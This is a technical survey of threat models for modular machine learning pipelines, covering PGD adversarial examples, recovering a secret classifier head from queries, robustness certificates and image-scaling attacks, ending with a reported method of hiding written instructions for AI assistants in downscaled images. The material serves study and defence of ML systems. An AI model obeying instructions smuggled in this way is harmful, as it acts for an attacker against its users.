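# Threat models for the stages of a modular machine learning pipeline

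## The parts of a pipeline and the points where an attacker can act

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of ways to resist them. In the best-known attack, a change to the input that a person would not notice, such as a slight shift in the brightness of some pixels, makes the system give a wrong answer. Many systems in use are assembled from parts that come from different places, although researchers often describe a system as a single function from input to answer. For example, a company might download a network that a laboratory trained, add a small piece of its own, and run the result on rented servers. An attacker may have a perfect copy of one part and never have seen another.

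A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what the attacker can change and by how much. In a modular system, an analyst has to work out most of these separately for each part, because the answers differ.

### A classifier in two parts

Suppose an online marketplace wants to sort sellers' photographs into permitted and prohibited goods but lacks the images and computing power to train an image network from scratch. Its engineers instead download a public encoder, a network that a laboratory has already trained on a very large collection of images. The encoder turns any photograph into a list of, say, 768 numbers, and photographs with similar content tend to get similar lists. The engineers leave the encoder unchanged, run a few thousand of their own labelled photographs through it, and fit a simple rule that uses the 768 numbers to classify each photograph as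 permitted or prohibited.

Write x for the photograph and f for the encoder or, more generally, the feature extractor. Its output h = f(x) is the representation. The rule is the head, g, and in the simplest case it is linear:

g(h) = Wh + b

W has one row of weights per class and b has one constant per class, so g returns a score for each class, and the model picks the class with the higher score. The whole pipeline is g(f(x)). With two classes, W and b hold 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 numbers, and these are the only secret in the model. The encoder typically has tens of millions of parameters or more, all on a public website. A seller of prohibited goods can download them as easily as the marketplace did.

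### How an attacker finds a harmful change

The loss measures how wrong a model's output is for a given correct label y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, while an attacker can raise it by changing only the input. Both use the gradient of the loss to choose their changes. The gradient with respect to the input contains one number for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

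Without a limit the exercise would be pointless, since the attacker could simply swap the photograph for another one. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under some stated distance. A common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞ for a change δ, and the attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(g(f(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

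The problem is meaningful only if ε, the limit on how far each pixel may move, is small enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that if every pixel may move by more than half of its full range, the attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell what the picture showed.

Their method for solving the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

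x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) )

The sign keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel value. The step size α sets how far the value moves, and the projection Π returns any value that leaves the allowed range to the edge of that range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. With these settings, a pixel value that starts at 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient stays positive. A fifth step would give 130, and the projection returns it to 128. Other pixel values go down, and some reverse direction midway because the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step. Mądry and colleagues start each run from a random point inside the allowed range instead of from x itself.

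The word "descent" in PGD's name can be confusing because the attack increases the loss, by descending on its negative. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead computes the loss for that answer and decreases it. Descriptions of PGD as minimising the loss fit this second version.

A single step of the full size ε, known as the fast gradient sign method, cut the accuracy of an unprotected network for handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 of its range. Extra steps matter more against a network hardened against attack. On one such CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after one step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses were close together.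 They therefore conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, although isolated points with higher loss may exist.

In a pipeline, the attacker has to compute the gradient with the chain rule, multiplying the rate at which the head's loss changes with h by the rate at which the extractor's output h changes with x. A seller who has downloaded the extractor f can compute the second rate exactly, but the first depends on the head's 1,538 parameters, which the marketplace keeps secret.

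### Six places to intervene

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an attacker might control part of the data, the labels, the parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. At deployment, the model is finished, and the attacker manipulates its inputs or tries to extract information from its outputs.

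The taxonomy has six attacker capabilities. Four are forms of control: over training data, the model, test inputs and source code. The fifth is query access, which lets the attacker submit inputs and read the predictions. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents attackers from choosing the labels on the training examples they plant.

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate across a pipeline, sorts them by role: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. In the marketplace, the client is a user, here a seller. Data owners and data providers supply the pictures, the model provider published the encoder, and the service provider is the host. Insiders have no separate role, but a disloyal employee of the marketplace would act as model trainer or model owner.

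| Stage | Who reaches it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input x | Users | The file they submit, or the object in front of the camera |
| Preprocessing | Code suppliers, the host, insiders | The code that decodes, resizes and rescales every input |
| Representation h | The host, insiders, anyone who can alter traffic between f and g | The 768 numbers themselves, whatever the photograph shows |
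| Output | The host, insiders (users can only read it) | The scores or the label, after the model has computed them |
| Stored parameters | The model supplier for f, before the download; the host and insiders for both f and g | Any weight, and so the behaviour on all later inputs |
| Training data | Data suppliers, insiders, users whose uploads later serve as training data | Pictures, labels or both |

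Users have the narrowest reach, but they can alter physical objects as well as digital files. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

The representation row is the exception, because none of the six NIST capabilities covers changing h while leaving the input, the code and the parameters alone. If f and g run in one program on one machine, a person who can overwrite h can usually overwrite the output too, and so has little reason to attack h. The representation becomes a separate point of attack when the encoder runs on one company's servers and the head on another's, or when the marketplace computes representations once and stores them in a database.

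Changes at the points in the last two rows persist. A supplier who alters the encoder affects every customer who builds on it, not just one decision, as a seller does by altering a photograph. Attackers at different points can also collude. For example, one can poison the training data to make another's attack on the finished model more effective.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first ten years, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. For a pipeline, it helps to split capability into access, which is the set of points the attacker can read, query or write to, and budget, which is how much the attacker may change there. Described this way, the seller might want a prohibited item to be labeled "permitted", know f exactly and guess that g is linear, be able to upload twenty photographs a day and read "accepted"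 or "rejected", and be limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8.

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's goal in three parts. The first is the property the attacker wants to violate. Getting a prohibited item accepted violates integrity, causing so many false rejections that honest sellers give up violates availability, and learning something about the training pictures violates privacy. The second is whether the attack concerns particular inputs or any input, and the third is whether the wrong answer has to be a particular class. Most papers call an attack "targeted" when it seeks a particular output and "untargeted" when any error will do. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for the choice of inputs, which can easily confuse readers who move between papers.

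Causing any error and causing a particular error are the same goal when there are only two classes, because only one wrong answer is possible, but they differ when there are many. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who targets systems built on a public encoder, knows little about their tasks, and is content with any error. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, who has downloaded the encoder and has no access to the downstream task, but counts an attack as successful only if it produces the prediction the attacker wanted. A success rate from one setting is therefore a poor guide to the success rate in the other.

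An attacker's budget, the limit on what they can change, also depends on where they enter the pipeline. For photographs, a bound ε on the size of the change works reasonably well as a stand-in for what a viewer would notice. It does not work for malicious software, because the modified program must still run and do its harm, so Biggio and Roli define the limit as a set of permitted modifications. For training data, the natural budget is the share of examples the attacker controls. For stored parameters, there is no obvious distance to limit, and the practical constraint is that the model must keep working well enough that nobody investigates.

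### Knowing one part and not another

Papers often describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and "black-box" for one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to query the system. "Gray-box" covers everything in between. It is a poor description because it fits both the seller who has every parameter of f and none of g and somebody who knows the architecture of both parts but the parameters of neither.

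An attacker's knowledge can be described more exactly by component. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists four components of a learning system: the training set, the feature representation, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. Biggio and Roli use the same four and put a hat on any that the attacker can only approximate. (Their f is the learning algorithm, not the extractor.) For example, an attacker may know the features and the type of classifier but have to collect similar data and train a stand-in, called a surrogate. That attacker's knowledge is (D̂, features, algorithm, ŵ), where D is the training data and w the parameters. The attacker hopes that changes which fool the surrogate will transfer to the real model.

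When f is itself a trained network, the list has to carry the data and the parameters twice, once for each part:

(D_f, w_f, D_g, w_g)

The seller's knowledge is (D̂_f, w_f, D̂_g, ŵ_g). Only w_f is exact, but it contains tens of millions of numbers. If the marketplace had fine-tuned the encoder on its own pictures, w_f would need a hat too, because the seller would know only the original weights.

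Attackers of this kind also appear in older work, where f was often a fixed procedure for measuring an email or a file. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) includes a "limited knowledge" attacker who knows the feature representation and the type of classifier but has neither the learned classifier nor its training data. This attacker may gather substitute data by, for example, sniffing network traffic. The attacker in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) knows even less about the classifier. That attacker knows the extracted features and has public labelled data, but has no information about the target classifier's architecture or parameters and cannot query it. The paper's main surrogate is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

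When a pipeline uses a public encoder, the part known to the attacker is now a large trained network. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies encoders for EEG, which records the brain's electrical signals, in a setting where the encoder is fully exposed but the model built on it is private. Several independent systems may use the same encoder, so the paper treats its exposure as a shared upstream risk rather than a weakness of a single model.

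How much missing knowledge weakens an attack has to be measured, and Mądry and colleagues did this for a whole network. Their hardened CIFAR-10 model was 87.3% accurate on clean images. Seven steps of PGD computed on the model's own parameters reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained only on clean images. These figures do not carry over directly to a seller with half of the true pipeline, who has less to guess than someone with only a copy, but they show that attackers with "some knowledge" can have very different degrees of success.

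*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes the difference by who moves first. When the attacker can read or query the model, the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds, which makes it a Stackelberg game. When the attacker has no access and relies on transfer, both sides in effect move at once. The seller can respond to f but, without queries, has to act without seeing g. One option is to ignore g and move h as far as possible from its original value.

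Attackers are rarely completely ignorant of the system they attack. Biggio and Roli observe that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what task the system performs and must have some idea of which changes could matter. For example, adding code that never executes will not affect a malware detector that analyzes only how programs behave when they run.

### Querying a part and querying the whole

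Duddu and colleagues separate an attacker's knowledge of the model from their interaction with it, which can involve no queries, one query, a fixed number, or an unlimited number. They also record whether a query returns only a label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes. They use "adaptive" for an attacker who revises queries based on earlier answers, whereas machine learning papers mostly use it for one who knows which defences are in place. In a pipeline, it also matters which function the attacker is querying.

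An attacker who can query only the whole pipeline, g(f(x)), sees only its final output. If that output includes scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. If it is only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But when an altered photograph is still labelled "rejected", the attacker can't tell how far the intermediate output, h = f(x), has moved.

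Querying f alone returns h. Anyone who has downloaded the encoder can do this without limit and without the marketplace noticing. A company that sells an encoder as an online service may also return h for each picture, but it doesn't reveal the parameters, so the customer must estimate gradients instead of computing them. Querying g alone would mean submitting any list of 768 numbers, including lists that no photograph produces, and few services would offer that to the public.

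A seller who holds f and can query the whole gets most of the way there anyway. For every photograph uploaded, the seller can compute h at home and pair it with the marketplace's answer. Suppose the answer includes the two class probabilities p₁ and p₂, which a classifier normally obtains from its scores by the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). Then

log(p₁/p₂) = (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂),

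where w₁ and w₂ are the two rows of W. This is a linear equation in 769 unknowns: 768 differences of weights and one difference of constants. Photographs whose representations are sufficiently varied give independent equations, and if the probabilities come back unrounded, 769 of them determine the decision rule completely. The seller then has both pieces of the gradient and can run PGD at home as if the head had been public from the start. If the marketplace returns only "accepted" or "rejected", each upload gives an inequality in place of an equation, and the seller can narrow the head down but never pin it exactly.

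## How attack objectives work when functions are composed

A seller who knows only the encoder has to solve a different optimisation problem from an insider who can overwrite stored representations, and success at one can be poor evidence about the other.

### Three objectives

The end-to-end objective is the one already given for PGD, now with any distance:

maximise L(g(f(x + δ)), y) over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

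The feature-level objective leaves out the head and the label:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The direct objective leaves the input alone and adds a change e to the representation, with a separate budget r:

maximise L(g(f(x) + e), y) over e with ‖e‖ ≤ r.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) calls end-to-end attacks "task-specific" and feature-level attacks "task-agnostic". *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) presents both the end-to-end and direct objectives as ways for a developer to generate hard cases during training. The developer uses the direct objective even though no attacker in the paper's threat model can write to h.

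The chain rule shows what each attacker has to know. Let J be the Jacobian of f, the table of rates at which each number in h changes with each pixel value. The gradient of the end-to-end objective with respect to δ is

Jᵀ ∇ₕL,

where ∇ₕL lists the rates at which the loss rises with each number in h. The attacker needs f for the first factor, and g and the label for the second. Write W_y for the row of W that belongs to class y. With cross-entropy, a linear head and one rival class j, ∇ₕL equals −(1 − p_y)(W_y − W_j), where p_y is the probability that the model gives to y. The direction is therefore the same for every photograph with that label, and only the length varies.

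For the feature-level objective it is convenient to take half the squared distance, which has its maximum in the same place. Its gradient is

Jᵀ (f(x + δ) − f(x)).

The shift in h replaces the head's gradient, so each step pushes h further in the direction it has already moved, and the attacker needs only f. At δ = 0, both the shift and the objective's gradient are zero, so the search must start elsewhere, such as at a random point within the budget.

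The gradient of the direct objective is ∇ₕL, evaluated at h + e, and does not involve J. The attacker needs the head, the current value of h and the ability to overwrite h. With two classes and a linear head, no search is needed because the best e has length r and points opposite to W_y − W_j.

| Objective | Needed from f | Needed from g | Label | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Parameters | Parameters | Yes | ε, in input units |
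| Feature-level | Parameters | Nothing | No | ε, in input units |
| Direct | The value of h, with write access | Parameters | Yes | r, in units of h |

The table assumes exact gradients, not estimates from queries.

There is no natural way to convert between the budgets ε and r. A bound on pixel changes treats all pixels alike, which is reasonable because they share a scale, but one number in h may vary between 0 and 0.1 and its neighbour between 0 and 50. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a distance that normalises for these differences in scale, and found no clear difference in their results. The feature-level attacker also has to choose a distance. Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average representation and then minimise the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, which depends only on the angle between them. Doubling the length of the centred vector is a large change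 in Euclidean distance but does not change the cosine similarity.

### A pipeline small enough to solve by hand

Take an extractor with two inputs that multiplies them by 4 and 1:

f(x) = (4x₁, x₂).

The head has two classes. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the score of the other class j, which equals w·h with w = W_y − W_j = (0.5, 2). The model is right when the margin is positive. Adding a constant term to the head would change the margin but not how much an attack shifts it. The attacker may change the input by at most 0.5 in Euclidean length.

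A feature-level attacker wants the longest shift in h. An input change (δ₁, δ₂) shifts h by (4δ₁, δ₂), so the attacker should put the whole budget into the first input. This shifts h by either (−2, 0) or (2, 0). The first shift lowers the margin by 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the second raises it by 1. Both have length 2, so the objective doesn't favor the harmful one, and an attacker who can't see the head has to guess or try both.

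An end-to-end attacker works with the composed function w·f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂, which weights the inputs equally. The best change therefore splits the budget evenly, at about (−0.354, −0.354), and lowers the margin by 0.5 × √8 ≈ 1.41. It shifts h by (−1.41, −0.354), a distance of 1.46. This shift is smaller than the one from the feature-level attack, but it lowers the margin more because part of it is in the second component of h, which the head weights four times as heavily as the first.

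To compare the direct attack with these, set r = 2, the length of the largest shift an allowed input can cause. The attacker moves h by 2 in the direction opposite to w. Since ‖w‖ = √4.25 ≈ 2.06, the margin falls by 2 × 2.06 ≈ 4.12.

Whether any of these attacks causes an error depends on the margin at the start. The remaining margin is:

| Starting margin | Feature-level | End-to-end | Direct, r = 2 |
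|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.20 | −0.21 (error) | −2.92 (error) |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | −2.12 (error) |
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.59 | 0.88 |

At 1.2, a tester who ran only the feature-level attack would wrongly call the prediction safe. At 2, running only the direct attack would lead the tester to report a weakness that no attacker limited to the input could exploit.

The feature-level attack does badly here because the extractor is most sensitive in one direction and the head in another. With the weights swapped to w = (2, 0.5), the feature-level attack changes the margin by 4, the end-to-end attack by 4.01 and the direct attack by 4.12, so the choice of attack hardly matters. A tester cannot tell from f alone which of the two heads follows it.

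### Representations that no input reaches

The direct attack on the original head moves h by about (−0.49, −1.94). To move h the same way through the input, an attacker would have to change x by (−0.12, −1.94), which has a length of 1.94, almost four times the budget. The allowed inputs move h only within an ellipse that reaches 2 units along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The ball of radius 2 around h contains this ellipse and has four times its area, and the direct attack moves h to a point in the ball that is outside the ellipse.

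In this pipeline, a large enough input change can still produce any h, but many extractors have representations that no input produces. If the last operation in f replaces negative numbers with zero, as the ReLU function does, then any e that makes a number in h negative creates a state that never occurs in normal use. Casper and colleagues note that the mappings between a network's layers are typically not surjective, meaning that some possible outputs have no input that produces them. They clip each perturbed activation to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, to lower the risk of training on irrelevant states. Clipping would remove the negative numbers, but it limits each number separately, so it would not remove a combination of ordinary values that never occur together.

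For language models, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves the much stronger claim that activation steering almost surely produces an internal representation that no prompt can produce. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's representations as it reads and writes. A model's vocabulary and context window are finite, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in the continuous space of representations.

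The proof uses the squared distance between the steered representation of one prompt and the natural representation of another, as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. If the distance is nonzero for even one parameter setting, randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of producing a match. The same holds after a finite number of training steps. Mishra and colleagues cover both random steering vectors and the usual practical choice, the difference between the average representations of two groups of prompts. An adversary could pick a vector that forces a match at one position in the text, but the representations would then almost surely differ at the next.

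The theorem concerns exact matches. It doesn't limit how close a prompt can come to a steered state, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work, and it doesn't cover models that store their numbers in heavily rounded form. An attacker also doesn't need an exact match to get a wrong output, because a linear head gives the same wrong output for every state on one side of its boundary. In the small pipeline at margin 1.2, the end-to-end attack succeeds without getting near the state that the direct attack reached. Mishra and colleagues accept that prompts may defeat a model's safeguards through quite different internal states, but their result does show that "some prompt breaks it" doesn't follow from "this steering vector breaks the model".

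If a ball contains every representation that an allowed input can reach, and no representation in the ball changes the answer, then no allowed input changes the answer.

### A condition under which the prediction cannot change

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, use this reasoning to derive a guarantee for pipelines with a linear head. (They write g for the extractor.) Suppose that the model predicts class y and that its score leads a rival j by m_j. An input change shifts the representation by u = f(x + δ) − f(x), and the lead becomes

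m_j + (W_y − W_j)·u.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths. The lead therefore falls by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ ‖u‖, and j cannot overtake y as long as ‖u‖ is at most m_j / ‖W_y − W_j‖. This has to hold for every rival and every allowed input change, so the full condition is

max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of m_j / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

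(At equality, the worst outcome is a tie.) The right-hand side is the distance from h to the nearest point where another class's score equals y's. That class need not have the second-highest score at h. For example, a class that scores 2 points below y and whose row differs from W_y by a vector of length 1 ties with y at a distance of 2, while a class that scores 3 points below y with a row difference of length 3 ties at a distance of 1.

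In the small pipeline, the largest shift is 2. Starting margins of 1.2, 2 and 5 put h at distances of 0.58, 0.97 and 2.43 from the boundary, so the condition holds only for the last. The prediction with a margin of 2 is also safe, because the best end-to-end attack still leaves a margin of 0.59. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. No allowed input can change a prediction with a starting margin between 1.41 and 4.12, but the theorem can't certify it. Nern and colleagues also found in their experiments that many predictions failed the condition but didn't change under the attack.

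For a direct attack of size r on a linear head, the corresponding condition is exact, because the attacker can cross the boundary once r exceeds the distance to it. The theorem is loose only when it is applied to attacks through the input, because it treats the longest reachable shift as if it could point in any direction.

The left-hand side of the condition has to be the true maximum shift, but Nern and colleagues estimate it with PGD, which returns only the largest shift it found. If the boundary is 2.43 away and PGD finds a shift of 2 when a better search would have found 2.5, the condition appears to hold when it doesn't. A proof needs an upper bound on the shift, and an attack algorithm can only supply a lower bound.

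### Bounding the rise in loss

Nern and colleagues also bound the damage on average over all inputs. For each of n images, take the largest shift in h that the budget allows, and average these to get the adversarial sensitivity score S. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of images,

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ C · M · S + B · √(ln(2/ρ) / (2n)).

Both losses on the left are expected values over the distribution of inputs. C is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the largest ratio of a change in the loss to the change in scores that causes it. M measures the size of the head's weights, and B is an upper limit on the loss. For cross-entropy, M is the length of the longest row of W, and C is 2 when the change in scores is measured by the largest change in any single score. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, minus the score of the correct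 class. If no score changes by more than t, neither term does, so the loss changes by at most 2t.

The proof works backwards from the loss to the input. Let δ be the change to an image that raises its loss most. The loss rises by at most C times the largest change in a score. By Cauchy–Schwarz, that change in score is at most M times the shift that δ causes in h. This shift can't exceed the maximum, so the maximum can replace it, even though δ may not be the change that shifts h furthest. Averaging over the images gives the bound C · M · S.

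The last term accounts for the error in generalizing from n images to the whole distribution. The rise in loss for each independently drawn image lies between 0 and B, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average rise is likely to be from its expected value. With 10,000 images, B = 10 and 95% confidence, the term is about 0.14, and halving it takes four times as many images. The inequality applies only if the model is fixed independently of the sample, so the images should not be the ones used to train the head.

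The bound can be very loose. If the small pipeline has the rows (0.25, 1) and (−0.25, −1), whose difference is w, the end-to-end attack raises the cross-entropy of the input with a margin of 2 from 0.13 to 0.44, a rise of 0.32 when calculated from unrounded values. The bound for this input is 2 × 1.03 × 2 ≈ 4.12. Part of the gap comes from the direction of the shift, as before, and part from the loss, which rises slowly while the model still favours the correct class.

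Another weakness of the term M is that two heads that behave identically can have very different bounds. Adding the vector (10, 0) to both rows changes both scores by the same amount for any h, so the predicted probabilities don't change. But the longest row now has a length of about 10.3, which raises the bound to about 41. The condition on single predictions doesn't have this problem, because it contains only differences between rows.

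The loss bound also applies to regression, for example when the loss is the distance between a prediction and its target, with C = 1. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to heads that need not be linear. It assumes only that the negative log-probability of each label changes by at most a constant times the movement of h, and this constant replaces C · M. In place of S, it uses an adversarial contrastive loss, which is low when an attacked image's representation stays close in angle to that of the clean image and away from those of other images. Converting an angle into a distance requires representations of a fixed length, because an angle ignores length. The bound also requires finding the head's constant, which can be calculated directly from the weights if the head is linear.

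### Multiplying the bounds of the stages

The same approach works for a chain of any length. The Lipschitz constant of a stage, Lip(f), is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If one stage stretches distances by at most 4 and the next by at most 2.06, the two together stretch them by at most 8.25. For K stages,

Lip(f_K ∘ … ∘ f₁) ≤ Lip(f_K) × … × Lip(f₁).

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled constants, explain how to compute the factors. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, that is, the most the matrix can lengthen a vector relative to its original length. The constant of ReLU is 1. Together with the scores from one run of the model, the product yields a guarantee about the input itself: with Euclidean distances, the predicted class cannot change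 while the input change is smaller than

margin / (√2 · Lip),

where Lip is the constant of the function from input to scores and the margin is the lead over the runner-up. The √2 allows for the leading score falling while its rival rises. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate concerns stability and not correctness. If the model is confidently wrong about a photograph, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for all similar ones.

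Using the product is safe because overestimating the constant only shrinks the certified distance. Working directly with the score difference in the small pipeline makes the √2 unnecessary. The product is 4 × 2.06 ≈ 8.25, while the true constant of 2x₁ + 2x₂ is 2.83. With a margin of 2, the product certifies input changes up to 0.24, although the prediction withstands changes up to 0.71.

The error can grow with every stage, because the product is calculated as if each stage stretched most in the same direction as the one before it. For example, if ten linear stages each double a different number and leave the rest unchanged, the whole chain stretches distances by at most a factor of 2, but the product of the ten constants is 1,024.

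Brau and colleagues call the product estimate "overly pessimistic" for ordinary trained networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as quick to compute but typically loose, and lists tighter methods. One of them, SeqLip, accounts for how the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up, which the product ignores. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in a manageable time as networks grow, and that the product can be arbitrarily loose.

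Much of the looseness comes from using one constant for all inputs. A global constant has to cover the worst pair of inputs anywhere, including inputs that look nothing like photographs, but an attacker with a small budget stays near one input x. A local constant covers only the neighbourhood of x. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) computes local constants for chains of layers that remain true upper bounds and approach the value given by the Jacobian at x as the neighbourhood shrinks. Among the methods in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, estimates from sampled gradients are tighter but aren't guaranteed to be upper bounds, and exact local constants are feasible only for small networks.

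For many public encoders, even the loose product isn't readily available. Brau and colleagues exclude attention layers from their statement that standard layers have finite Lipschitz constants, and the encoders that Pulfer and colleagues attacked are vision transformers, which are made up largely of attention layers. Even with better estimates, no valid certificate can exceed the true distance to the decision boundary, which ordinary training doesn't specifically aim to increase.

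## Preprocessing and hand-built features

The bounds on f apply to the input f receives, which is rarely the file a user submits. An image system decodes the file, crops and resizes the picture to the encoder's input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, and may also compress it or round its pixel values. A language system cuts text into tokens, short pieces from a fixed list, and replaces each with its number on that list. We write t for all these steps, so the pipeline becomes g(f(t(x))). In malware detection, f is often hand-written code that turns a program file into a list of numbers, for example with a 1 for each system function the program calls.

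### A picture that changes when it shrinks

An image-scaling attack hides one picture inside another. On the marketplace, buyers would see the seller's full-size photograph of a prohibited item, while the encoder would receive a shrunken copy that shows a teapot. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated the attack on cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though these services did not disclose how they resized pictures.

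Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to pixels that resizing algorithms skip. In their example, a row of nine pixels shrinks to two. The first new pixel is the average of the original third and fourth, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six original pixels can have any value without affecting the result.

The same thing happens in two dimensions. Nearest-neighbour scaling can shrink an 8 × 8 picture to 2 × 2 by copying one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. If every pixel starts with brightness 200 and an attacker sets the four copied pixels to 0, the small picture is black. In the large picture, the other 60 pixels still have brightness 200, and the average brightness falls only to 187.5.

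Let β be the old width divided by the new width, and let σ be the kernel width, the number of neighbouring pixels in each direction that the algorithm combines into one new pixel. For a square picture, the share of pixels that affects the result is at most

(σ / β)².

In the 8 × 8 example, this share is (1/4)² = 1/16, or 4 pixels of 64. The attacker can lower the share by submitting a larger picture. If a seller uploads a 2,240 × 2,240 pixel photograph and the system shrinks it to 224 × 224 by nearest-neighbour scaling, only 1% of its pixels affect the smaller image.

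Algorithms that average several pixels take a little more work. If S is the picture that people should see and T the one that the model should see, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that produces T to within a tolerance τ:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖t(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ.

Each pixel in the resized image is a weighted sum of original pixels, so the attacker's optimization problem is a quadratic program, which existing software can solve. The problem doesn't involve f or g, so the attacker needs to know only the resizing algorithm and the output size. The attack would work even on an encoder that withstood every PGD attack.

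The scaling attack changes a few pixels by a large amount, which a person looking at a large photograph can overlook. A tester who uses the usual limit on how much each pixel may change would never find it. If the limit is 8, a pixel copied into the scaled image can't change by more than 8 either, so a value of 200 can fall only to 192.

Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 participants to find out when people overlook the hidden picture. With the resizing code in OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling ratio β exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed. The methods have the same names in all three libraries, but OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed kernel widths of 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic, while Pillow widened the kernel in proportion to β and so skipped no pixels.

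More recently, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated attacks on deployed assistants, including several Gemini products, in which written instructions appeared only in the downscaled image the model received.

### Resizing that uses every pixel

The simplest fix is area scaling, which replaces each block with its average. In the 8 × 8 example, every new pixel would be 187.5 instead of 0, and an attacker who wanted a black result would have to make the whole large picture black. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area scaling. Both made the classifier predict the hidden picture's class every time, but they overwrote so much of the original picture that the hidden one was visible in every case.

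Area scaling still lets the altered pixels contribute a little, and the leftover noise sometimes causes a wrong prediction. A selective median filter avoids this by repairing the image before resizing. It finds the pixels that the resizing algorithm will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, excluding neighbours that the algorithm will also use. In the example, all the remaining neighbours are 200, so the four black pixels return to 200. The filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attack images and changed the prediction for about 1% of untouched ones. Attackers who knew about the filter had to change roughly 40% of the pixels around each sampled point before the filter began to fail, and changing 20% already left obvious traces.

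Trail of Bits nevertheless advises against looking for the safest algorithm. It recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images, and showing users exactly what the model receives. This advice is more compatible with the 2020 results than it seems, because those tests involved a harder attack, in which the attacker had to turn a photograph of one object into a photograph of another. An attacker hiding instructions only has to make them legible to the model, and can choose a suitable background. Area scaling may therefore not stop hidden instructions, despite the evidence that it stops the harder attack.

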